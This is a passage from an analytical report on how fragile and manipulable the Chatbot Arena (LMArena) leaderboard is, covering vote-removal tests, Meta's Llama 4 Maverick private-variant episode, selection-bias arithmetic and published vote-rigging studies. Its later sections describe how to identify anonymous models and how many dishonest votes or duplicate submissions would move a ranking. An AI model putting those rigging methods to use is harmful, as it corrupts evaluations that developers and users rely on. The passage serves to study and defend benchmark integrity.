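The last step confirms that a reported change is real and not an error in the approximation. The process took less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes. But it can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the ranking, because several votes may have a large effect together even if none does alone.

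Oyarhoseini and colleagues later tested reversing votes as well as removing them. Reversing a vote has about twice the effect of removing it, because it also adds the opposite result. On the same 57,477 votes, they changed the leader by reversing three votes or removing five. The table shows how many changes each team needed to replace the leader in five datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
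|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 votes | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Arena, questions about images | About 29,800 votes | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 votes | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 votes | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 games | 17 | 24 | 15 |

The two teams' figures for web development differ tenfold, so these counts are better read as enough to change the ranking than as the smallest possible. Differences in how the teams prepared the data may also have contributed to the gap.

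The basketball result shows that a ranking can be this fragile even without careless voters. Games have official results, yet removing 17 of nearly 110,000 changed the top team. MT-bench's ranking was much harder to overturn. It used 80 carefully written questions and mostly graduate-student judges, which Huang and colleagues suggest made the results clearer. It also compared only six models, so the gap at the top may have been wider.

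### How alarming is this result?

Both teams looked for the most damaging votes. Losing votes at random does much less harm. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Arena text votes, about 575, in each of 100 trials, and the original leader stayed first in 77 of them. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed first 97% of the time. In every other dataset they tested, the leader stayed first in all 100 random removals of 1%.

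The 23 changes of leader in the Arena trials also show how close the top two models were. A rough calculation from the two survival rates puts the leader's margin at less than a tenth of its standard error. On that evidence alone, the leader had about a 53% chance of being the better model.

The size of the influence scores supports a similar conclusion. For a model with about 1,800 battles, the average in this dataset, deleting one surprising loss raises the score by roughly 0.4 points, so deleting two could overturn a lead of only about one point. Arena publishes whole-number scores, which might have shown the two models as equal or one point apart. The fact that two votes could reverse their order therefore mostly shows that they were tied.

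Near-ties are common at the top. In an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which describes the company's published ranking code, five neighbouring models have scores from 1071.3 to 1079.4, and all five confidence intervals overlap. Removing a few votes matters little to a reader who ignores the exact order of such models.

Wider gaps between models are harder to overturn. When Huang and colleagues took out all battles involving the second-place model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of two. When they also took out the third- to fifth-place models, it required removing 63. The number also depended on the part of the ranking. Removing one vote was enough to change which models were in the top ten or the top twenty, but changing which were in the top three required removing 29.

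Suppose the leader is seven points ahead, as in the current ranking (November 2026), and the runner-up has 10,000 votes. By the same arithmetic, someone would need to remove roughly 100 to 200 of the runner-up's losses to move it into first place, depending on how surprising those losses were. Although that is only 1% or 2% of the runner-up's votes, it is far more than two votes.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test than a change in the order of two scores. They counted how many votes had to be removed or reversed for the lower model to overtake the higher one with no overlap between their confidence intervals. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place in the Arena text data, the number of removals rose from two to 19, and the number of reversals from one to 12. Across their seven datasets, the stricter test required about 13 times as many changes on average. In each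 dataset they chose the boundary already closest to passing the stricter test, so most boundaries would probably be harder to overturn.

Ranks based on confidence intervals can still be fragile. Huang and colleagues found that removing 29 votes brought another model into the group sharing first place. This is a smaller change than replacing the leader, and under any rule with a cutoff, some models will miss it so narrowly that a few votes can change the result. But readers could be misled if they treat membership of the top group as a firm distinction.

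The tests are most useful where the confidence intervals rest on doubtful assumptions. Arena's intervals treat votes as independent, but one person can cast many votes and may bring the same tastes or habits to all of them. The result would be an unlucky coincidence if the 29 votes came from unconnected people, but if one prolific visitor cast them all, that person's tastes would have decided which models shared first place. Influence scores can identify the votes worth checking, but a surprising vote isn't necessarily a bad one, and deleting every upset would make the strongest models look stronger than they are.

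The order of the whole list is much steadier than first place. In the Arena text data, Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed 30 votes chosen to disturb the full ranking as much as possible. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement with the original ranking, fell from 1 to about 0.985, so only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models changed order. Thirty random changes had almost no effect.

### Removing a whole model

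Taking out one model and all its battles can rearrange the others, even though their own battles with one another are unchanged. Suppose A, B and C have each met 100 times, with these results:

- B beats A 52 to 48.
- A beats C 80 to 20.
- B beats C 60 to 40.

A has 128 wins, B has 112 and C has 60. Every pair has met equally often, so Bradley-Terry ranks the models by total wins, in that order. Without C, only the battles between A and B remain, and B comes first because it won more of them. A ranked higher only because it beat C more often than B did.

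*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) connects this behaviour to the Borda count, an election rule that gives candidates points for every rival a voter ranks below them. Under this rule, adding or removing a third candidate can reverse the order of two others. Models have different specialities, so a model's position depends partly on which opponents it meets. If a single strength score described each model perfectly, adding or removing a model would reverse the order of two others only by chance.

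Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from each dataset. In the Arena text data, this deleted 6.2% of the votes. Of the 63 remaining models, 28 changed places, by up to ten places, and five places in the top ten were affected. But only about 1.5% of pairs of models changed order, so most of the ranking survived. In MT-bench, removing the most influential model deleted 30% of the votes but didn't change the order of the others.

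Removing the models with the most battles tended to change the ranking of the others most, but the relationship was only moderate. A heavily tested model may provide indirect evidence about how many other models compare, because models that rarely meet each other have all faced it. Removing that model takes this evidence away, so some of the reordering may come from extra noise as well as from models being good at different things.

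Retiring a model from Arena can affect the ranking differently from deleting it. If its past votes stay in the calculation, the ranking doesn't change on the day it leaves. But later models can't be matched against it, so they face a different set of opponents than earlier models did. LMSYS could check whether this had distorted the older GPT-4's score by bringing that version back, but only while the developer still makes it available.

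## Do private tests and extra exposure give some developers a lasting advantage?

When a developer tests several private variants on Arena and releases the top scorer, the part of that model's lead that came from luck fades as new votes arrive. But the developer may also have found the variant that Arena's voters like best, and may have collected conversations for training its next model. New votes don't remove those advantages. Private testing became publicly controversial in spring 2025, after Meta advertised the Arena score of a model it had not released.

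### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, in April 2025. Its launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, that version ranked second, and fifth with style control, Arena's adjustment for features of presentation. Testers soon reported that Maverick did much worse on other platforms than its Arena rank suggested.

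Arena described the ranked version as customised to appeal to human voters and said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on April 8. Arena released more than 2,000 of its battle results and added the downloadable version to the site. That version ranked 32nd, below older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

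Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that the Llama 4 version on Arena was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid custom versions, and that the model's name on Arena included the word "Experimental". But Meta did not explain that the results didn't apply to the model people could download. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

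The gap between second and 32nd place was far too large to be luck. Voters had rated two different models and preferred one of them, so more votes would not have corrected the error. Arena's current rules require a developer that lists a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

### Counting the private variants

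Later that month, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of 243 public models from 42 developers. They used past versions of the leaderboard and records of about two million battles. These records left out private tests, so the researchers also ran a program that collected 5,864 battles on Arena between January and March 2025. The program asked models who had made them and attributed private variants to the developers they consistently named. It voted only for ties to avoid disturbing the ranking, and Arena also discards votes when a model reveals its identity.

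The program found 64 private models from ten developers on the main ranking. Meta had 27 in the weeks before it launched Llama 4, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta had another 16 on the ranking for questions about images, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

These counts are approximate, because models sometimes misidentify their makers and the researchers couldn't attribute another 14 models. The period also included Meta's launch, so a longer study might have made Meta look less exceptional. Private testing was common. Around spring 2025, LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

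The paper disclosed that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. Arena also had reasons to defend its ranking. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that larger companies submitted more because they built more. LMArena had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

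LMArena also denied that its policy was unstated, saying its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The May 2024 version from LMSYS describes anonymous tests, private results and the developer's right to withdraw a model. But it doesn't mention testing several variants at once, so a small developer could have read it without realising that this was allowed. LMArena promised to make the permission explicit, and had done so in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* by mid-2025.

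### How much luck adds

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants and picks the one with the highest score. With roughly 1,200 votes per variant, each score has a standard error of about 10 points. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error, about half the 95% margin. Because the variants are equally good, the highest score is the one with the largest upward error. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the chosen variant's first score is about 15 points too high.

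Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives the general formula for *K* variants:

expected excess = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

Each Z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and σ is the standard error of one score. The table applies the formula to equally good variants, assuming that they meet opponents of their own level and never tie.

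| Variants tested | Expected largest draw | Excess with a standard error of 10 points | Excess with 3,000 votes per variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points | 14 points |

Each additional variant a developer tests adds less to its top score through luck. When the standard error is 10 points, testing 50 variants instead of 10 adds only about 7 points. Collecting more votes on each variant reduces this inflation for any number of variants.

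Estimates of how much private testing raises a model's score differ widely. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and reported about 100 points for ten variants in a summary of their paper, but about 50 points for twenty in the main text. LMArena replied that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely scores vary. Its own simulation, which started from real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

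LMArena's estimate is much closer to the gain that luck alone would produce. Messing, who was not part of the dispute, projects a gain of 10 points from 27 variants with 3,464 votes each, the median number at launch. Both figures are slightly below the table's, as expected, because ties make scores less noisy. A gain of 50 points from twenty variants would require scores to vary by about 27 points, more than four times the standard error at 3,000 votes. Most of that variation would have to come from real differences between the variants.

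The gain from testing many variants depends heavily on how many votes each model receives. Messing finds that with only 163 votes per model, testing 27 variants would bring a gain of 45 points. Even a 10-point gain would exceed the seven-point gap between first and second place in November 2026, though *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, calls the effect negligible.

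Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on Arena by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were consistent with equal strength. This is correct, because two identical models with margins of about 20 points would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer allowed to choose between the two scores could still publish the 1069, which is about 8 points above their average.

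Identical copies would gain much less from repeated attempts on a fixed test, because they would answer the same questions and make mostly the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 similar variants may need only the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. On Arena, different visitors judge each copy on different prompts, so each copy has a largely separate chance of getting a high score by luck.

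Yang and Chen examined how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before a published lead stopped being convincing. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by fixed tests, one first-place lead of 2.61 standard errors remained convincing with as many as 11 hidden variants, under a cautious correction that assumes nothing about how similar the variants are. The same correction can be applied to Arena. If the gap between two models has a standard error of 10 points, a lead of about 16 points is convincing when the developer tested one variant, but a developer that tested 27 needs a lead of about 29 points.

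However, the small size of a lead is often a bigger reason for doubt than hidden variants. Yang and Chen examined 394 leads between neighbouring models, and 391 were too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one model.

### What fresh votes remove

If Arena keeps the old votes after release, the chosen variant's remaining excess is roughly:

remaining excess = original excess × old votes / (old votes + fresh votes)

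In the example of ten variants with 1,200 votes each, the 15-point excess falls to about 8 points after 1,200 fresh votes, 4 after 3,600 and 1.5 after 10,800. Arena can remove the excess immediately by counting only fresh votes, as it did for Claude Fable 5 on four rankings in July 2026.

In 2025 LMArena promised a weaker remedy. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. If a developer tested 27 equally good variants with 2,000 votes each, the highest-scoring variant's score would start about 16 points too high and still be about 8 points too high when LMArena removed the label.

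The launch publicity can also last longer than the error. Google's experimental Gemini took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI's new version of GPT-4o took it on November 20, and another Gemini model regained it a day later. Each company could announce that its model led the ranking. Singh and colleagues think such rapid changes suggest the companies were testing several variants at once. That is plausible, although a company could also have had its next model ready for other reasons.

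### When the variants really differ

Fresh votes don't remove an advantage that comes from choosing a better variant. Suppose the true strengths of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each score has a standard error of 10. On average, the highest first score will be about 34 points above the developer's average variant. About 27 of those points reflect a real difference in strength, and the other 7 or so are luck that will fade as new votes come in.

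Singh and colleagues tested this too, using two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that did well on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margins of error were roughly 20 to 30 points, so chance could explain part of the 38-point gap, but the gap was more than twice its standard error. Both versions had done well in Cohere's own tests, and Cohere had no obvious reason from those tests to expect such a difference.

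*Feedback on Figure 7* argues that private testing is a benefit, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. The Decoder quotes Arena as saying, similarly, that it is good if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. This argument is reasonable when Arena's voters want the same things as the model's eventual users. If they don't, the developer may choose a variant that is more pleasant in a short chat but worse at long technical work.

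Choosing a variant this way is also unfair if only some developers do it. In the example, a rival whose variants were 20 points better on average, but which submitted one at random, would still end up about 7 points behind. The rival would presumably use its own tests to choose a good variant, but those tests may not predict what Arena's voters like. Opening private tests to everyone reduces the unfairness but doesn't remove it, because a company that can afford to train 27 variants has more to choose from than one that can afford two.

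### Who gets the battles

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, based on their shares of battles. Proprietary models together received 61.4%, compared with 29.7% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 8.9% for fully open-source models.

LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues' paper had put the share of open models at 8.8% by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama, and gave its own figure of 40.9%. But the paper's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides roughly agree on the amount and disagree mainly about which models count as open.

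Proprietary models received more of the data partly because there were more of them, about 119 compared with 83 open-weight and 41 fully open-source models. The average proprietary model received about 0.52% of the data, the average open-weight model 0.36% and the average fully open-source model 0.22%. This difference per model is real, but much smaller than the totals for OpenAI and Google suggest.

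Singh and colleagues also reported that a single Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Both figures are exaggerated because each is the highest of many noisy daily rates, taken from a sample of about 150 battles a day, but chance can hardly explain a tenfold gap.

LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. Visitors looking for useful answers would probably welcome this, but it means that weaker and less familiar models are measured more slowly. At the recent pace of about 15,000 text votes a day, a model in 34% of battles would collect 3,000 votes in about 14 hours, while a model in 3.3% would need six days.

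### What Arena's data is worth

A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt that Arena sends to the model. Under the rules in early 2025, a developer whose model ran on another company's service could request only 20% of the data involving that model. Private variants also bring in more prompts. Cohere's share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases. With so few repeats, memorising old answers would help a developer little. Learning which kinds of request are common and which kinds of answer win could help more.

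To estimate the value of such data, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training examples taken from Arena battles. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. They also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

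| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper reports the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. If Arena voters had judged the answers the same way, the rise would equal about 200 points on Arena's scale. The MMLU scores did not improve, so the extra skill did not carry over to exam questions.

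LMArena replied that no reliable conclusions about Arena can be drawn from the experiment, because it used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its ranking of models correlates 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena's data would improve as much when judged by human voters as it did when judged by GPT-4o.

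The experiment also doesn't show that the benefit is specific to Arena's data. The other training examples covered following instructions, maths, code and several languages, so ordinary conversations from another chat service might have helped just as much. Singh and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, because large developers may have five to ten times as much Arena data. But those developers often have popular assistants of their own, so each additional Arena conversation may help them less than it would help a small company.

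### Is there a feedback loop?

Extra battles don't raise a model's expected score by themselves, but they could help its developer stay ahead by providing training data. A leading model appears more often, so its developer collects more conversations and can use them to make the next model suit Arena's voters better. If that model also leads, the cycle repeats.

Some evidence supports each step. Arena confirmed that it favoured strong models, appearing in more battles gives a developer more prompts, and the training experiment suggests that such data helps. But no one seems to have measured whether the whole loop has changed the ranking. That would require knowing which developers trained on their Arena data and how their models would have ranked without it.

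If the loop were powerful, the developers with the most data in 2025 should have stayed ahead. Google did, but OpenAI, which had received slightly more data than Google, had no model in the top fifteen of the text ranking in November 2026, while Anthropic and Meta both did. OpenAI's large share of the data evidently didn't secure it a lasting lead, but this is weak evidence about the size of the effect because many other things changed in that time.

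Arena found a more direct advantage from exposure in 2026. In March it began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which users talk to one model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. When it prepared to count these votes in May, it noticed that models did better if they came from the same company as the model the user had just been talking to. Without a correction, this would tend to favour companies whose models users often choose for direct chats. Arena added a term to the Bradley-Terry fit to estimate the advantage and remove it from the scores.

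### Retired models

A model that no longer appears in battles keeps the score it earned from earlier visitors, although later visitors may ask different things. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model was unusually good at Russian but left in 2023, few of its battles would have been in Russian, so its score would understate how well it would do with later visitors.

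The researchers simulated the effect of retiring a model, using four models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When the tasks changed halfway through, retiring one model changed the order of all four. A second simulation showed that the ranking can also go wrong if retirements leave too few battles between groups of models. The researchers chose the win rates and battle patterns themselves, so the simulations show what could happen, but not how much retirements distorted Arena's actual scores.

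By April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, but Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. This happened to 88% to 89% of open models, compared with 80% of proprietary models. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly and began a public list in June 2025. Its current rules give example reasons for retiring a model, such as a newer version in the same series, but no fixed criteria.

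### The rules now

Singh and colleagues made five proposals. The table compares them with Arena's current rules.

| Proposal in 2025 | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena gives private results to the developer, which may withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit, such as three variants at a time | No fixed limit, subject to Arena's capacity |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for user experience and the ranking's integrity |
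| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No quota |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The rules also require every battle to include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles to include only public models. Up to 80% could therefore include a private variant, although the actual share may be much lower. Arena's April 2026 rules allowed extra battles for new and leading models. The current version no longer mentions these but still permits adjustments, so the change in wording doesn't show whether Arena has stopped favouring leaders.

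The "preliminary" label now in use covers more cases than the one LMArena promised, because it applies no matter how few variants the developer tried. But it is less precise, because it stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, and the rules set no number.

In mid-2025 LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public ranking from July 1, with the models' names, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. Under its current rules, it promises only a fraction of the data. Even if it published every vote, the votes would not show how many variants a developer had tested and withdrawn.

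When Singh and colleagues later published the study at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, their abstract attributed the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta. No later audit seems to have repeated the count. Yang and Chen recommend that a ranking's operator obtain from each developer the number of variants and a record showing that the developer fixed the list before seeing any results. Without that record, a developer could use one round of scores to design the next variants, and the calculations above would no longer apply.

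## How many dishonest votes would it take to move a model, and has it been done?

In simulations, about 700 dishonest votes moved a model from second place on Arena to first, and about 3,100 moved another from fifth to first. The simulations leave out most of the protections that a real attacker would face. Nobody has shown that anyone has manipulated the real rankings this way. One person has claimed to have done it for money, but Arena disputed the claim.

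Someone who wants to rig blind votes must first work out which models wrote the replies. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested how hard this is on 22 models in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who removed individual votes.) They collected 50 replies from each model to each of many prompts and trained a simple program to identify models from the words in their replies. With well-chosen prompts, it told most target models from the others more than 95% of the time. Using only the length of the reply was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

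Identifying which model wrote a reply is harder than recognising one target model. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a program to identify which of 25 models wrote a reply, and it was right about 79% of the time on prompts that were not in its training data. They also collected 360 replies from three models through Arena, and the program identified 328 correctly. A developer can recognise its own model more easily than an outsider, because it knows the model's training data and may run the servers that produce the replies.

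An accuracy of 95% is less useful on the site than in the test, where half the replies came from the target model. On a site that shows 129 models equally often, a given model appears in only about 1.6% of battles. If the program wrongly flags 5% of the other battles, it will raise about three false alarms for every correct identification. Votes cast on these false alarms favour other models more or less at random, so they help the target little but add to the attacker's work.

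### Votes for one model

To estimate how many dishonest votes it would take to move a model, Huang, Nasr and colleagues added simulated ones to about 1.7 million real votes. Their attacker voted for the target model whenever the program recognised it and otherwise didn't vote.

| Move | Target's existing votes | Dishonest votes | Battles the attacker opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
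| 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

Voting against a rival took similar effort. It took 557 votes to push the leader down to second place.

The main practical obstacle, shown in the last column, was that the target rarely appeared, so the attacker had to open about 65 battles for every useful vote. But Arena doesn't always show models equally often. If a new model appeared in 34% of battles, the highest daily rate in the 2025 audit by Singh and colleagues, an attacker could cast 3,127 votes for it in about 9,200 battles instead of 206,000. Giving new models extra battles helps Arena measure them quickly, but it also makes their rankings easier to rig.

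The number of votes needed depends mostly on how many votes the target already has, not on the size of the whole site. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a forced win over an equally strong opponent raises a model's score by roughly

348 / *n* points

where *n* is the model's existing number of votes. Closing a seven-point gap therefore takes about 200 forced wins for a model with 10,000 votes, and about 1,000 for a model with 50,000. In both cases that is 2% of the model's votes. Arena's nine million text votes offer little protection to a model that has only 3,000 of them, since 60 forced wins would be enough.

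Later honest votes dilute dishonest ones, just as they dilute early luck. If a model with 10,000 votes gains seven points from dishonest votes and then receives another 10,000 honest votes, about half the gain disappears. An attacker therefore has to keep voting to maintain the advantage, unless the goal is only to reach first place on a particular day.

### Votes between other models

An attacker can also help a model by voting in battles that don't include it. In the earlier example of three models ranked by total wins, A came first with 128, ahead of B with 112. Suppose someone changes 17 of A's wins over C to losses. A falls to 111, and B takes first place although none of B's results changed.

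This tactic is familiar from elections that use the Borda count, where a supporter of B can hurt A by ranking A below weak candidates as well as below B. Fleisig and colleagues connect it to Arena by citing Siththaranjan and colleagues, who found that when voters have different tastes, a Bradley-Terry fit orders candidates as a Borda count would, by their average chance of being preferred to the others. A loss to an obscure model therefore also counts against a leader, so an attacker can vote against the leader without waiting for the favoured model to appear.

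Votes on battles between other models can also change the gap between a favoured model and its rival, because each score depends on how strong a model's opponents were. Suppose favoured model A has met only C, rival B has met only D, and C and D have also met each other. Each of these pairs has split 100 battles evenly, so all four models have the same score. If someone adds ten votes for C over D, C's lead over D becomes about 32 points. A is still level with C, and B is still level with D, so A now leads B by about 32 points too. One such vote has far less effect on Arena, where each model has met many others.

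Min and colleagues compared rigging every battle with rigging only those that included the target model. They used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and assumed at first that the attacker could identify every model. After 20,000 new battles, rigging every vote had raised the targets about ten places on average, while rigging only the targets' own battles had raised them about four.

Min and colleagues call the wider strategy more efficient, which is true per battle opened but not per dishonest vote. The target would have appeared in only about 310 of the 20,000 battles. Rigging those 310 raised it four places, and rigging the other 19,700 raised it about six more. An attacker who finds it hard to open many battles would prefer to rig them all, while one who fears detection might prefer to rig only those in which the target appears.

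The wider strategy also worked under weaker assumptions. The target models still rose four to six places when the attacker could not identify the models in half the battles, and five or six places when a target never appeared in the new battles. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users made little difference.

A more realistic test used 25 models, about 23,000 votes and the imperfect program for identifying the models. The targeted models rose about five places on average when the attacker had the full record of past votes, but about three with only the public scores. Publishing every vote would let outsiders check Arena's ranking, but it would also help people who want to rig it.

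Fleisig and colleagues ran similar tests on about 100,000 Arena votes for 55 models. For each model in turn, they added as many as 10,000 votes chosen to help it. The largest gain was 20 places, and 23 of the models rose by more than ten. A simpler rule, voting for the target when it appeared and otherwise for the weaker model, raised models by at most 15 places but lifted more of them into the top five. Moving up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

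The table compares these results with those in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, in which Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tested three models ranked between 21st and 39th.

| Study | Votes in the data | Simulated voting | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 3,127 votes for the target | 4, from 5th to 1st |
| Min and colleagues, target's battles only | About 1.7 million | About 310 useful votes in 20,000 battles | About 4 on average |
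| Min and colleagues, every battle | About 1.7 million | 20,000 votes | About 10 on average |
| Zhao and colleagues | About 55,000 | 10% of votes dishonest | 4 to 9 |
| Fleisig and colleagues | About 100,000 | Up to 10,000 votes | Up to 20 |

The number of places a model rises is a poor measure for comparing these studies, because a rise of ten places in a crowded part of the table may take fewer points than a rise from second to first. Fleisig and colleagues found that the best predictor of how far voting could move a model was the number of competitors within 50 points above it.

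They also found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. On that basis, 10,000 votes in their data would correspond to about 920,000 in Arena's text ranking. That is as many as all voters cast in two months at the recent pace, and would be very hard to hide. But some of Arena's specialised rankings, such as those for code and search, are about as small as the dataset they tested.

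### Careless votes and chosen prompts

Some bad votes come from people who don't care about the result. Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes in their data with random ones. One of their three models rose five places, another fell five and the third stayed where it was.

Random votes shrink the gaps between models but don't favour any of them, so these movements were mostly chance. Randomising a tenth of an average model's battles would typically shift its score by about four points up or down, which can move it several places in the middle of the table. The model that later rose five places fell two with 5% random votes. More votes would reduce this noise.

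Careless votes are hard to filter out because honest people disagree so much. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate essay-like answers on qualities such as reasoning and style, with clear guidelines and no time limit. Their agreement never exceeded 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An unusual vote may therefore come from a careless visitor, a dishonest one, or a careful one with different tastes.

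An attacker can even move a model while judging every battle honestly, by choosing prompts that suit it. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by adding battles in the language where each model ranked highest. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with prompts in Hungarian. When they grouped prompts by traits such as maths or creativity instead of by language, the largest gain was 14 places.

These gains may be exaggerated. Fleisig and colleagues copied existing battles in each language, up to 10,000 times in all, instead of collecting new votes, and they accepted any language with at least 20 battles. If a model had been lucky in 20 Hungarian battles, copying them would multiply that luck, whereas in new battles the luck would average out and leave only a real advantage in the language.

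Choosing prompts is also less clearly cheating. A Hungarian who uses Arena every day for work would have the same effect as an attacker who chooses Hungarian prompts. Arena could limit the influence of both by weighting groups of similar prompts equally, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give Hungarian prompts.

### Copies and added models

Developers can affect the ranking through the models they submit as well as through votes. In the three-model example, A came first only because C was included. If someone added an identical copy of C and it got the same results, A's lead over B would grow from 16 wins to 36.

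Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic nomination. For each of the 55 models, they looked for the competitor whose copies would help it most and added up to ten copies. One model rose from 19th to fourth, but most gains were between one and seven places. Combining added copies with chosen prompts produced the largest gain in the study, 45 places, but only nine models rose more than ten places this way.

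The simulation of added models has the same weakness as the one with prompts. Each added model was given the original's battles, including any lucky results, whereas a real copy would face new voters. An attacker would also need to get ten near-identical models onto Arena. A milder version of the effect may already exist, because developers submit whole families of related models. Removing one family from the data shifted other models by up to four places relative to one another, although part of the shift came from having fewer votes.

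A developer can also submit copies of the model it wants to promote. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) compare each copy to a lottery ticket, because it collects its own votes and has its own chance of a lucky score. If ten developers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them submits five copies instead, it has 5 of the 14 entries, and its chance rises to about 36%.

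Entering copies of a model resembles the private testing described in the previous section, except that all the copies are public. It needs no dishonest votes and works even if the Bradley-Terry formula describes voters perfectly. Each copy is also a new opponent for every other model, which can help or hurt the original. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect becomes small with enough votes, so an extra copy helps a developer whose model has a real but uncertain chance of winning.

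They used Arena's published scores as of January 1, 2026 to estimate how much adding copies of a model improves its rank. They treated those scores as the models' true strengths, generated artificial votes and added one to five copies of each model. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The gains were larger for models with many close competitors and in rankings with fewer votes per pair of models, such as coding and expert prompts.

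Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which developers must rank their own models. A model's score can't exceed that of any model its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer submits two identical models and ranks X above Y. If X scores 1,490 and Y scores 1,510, Y's score drops to 1,490. If X scores higher than Y, nothing changes. Either way, the developer's best score is X's, so submitting a second copy doesn't give the developer another chance at a high score through luck.

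The rule doesn't require Arena to detect copies, which would be difficult if a developer changed each one slightly. But it could penalise a good model whose developer ranked it too low. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest a version that ignores the developer's order once the models' confidence intervals no longer overlap.

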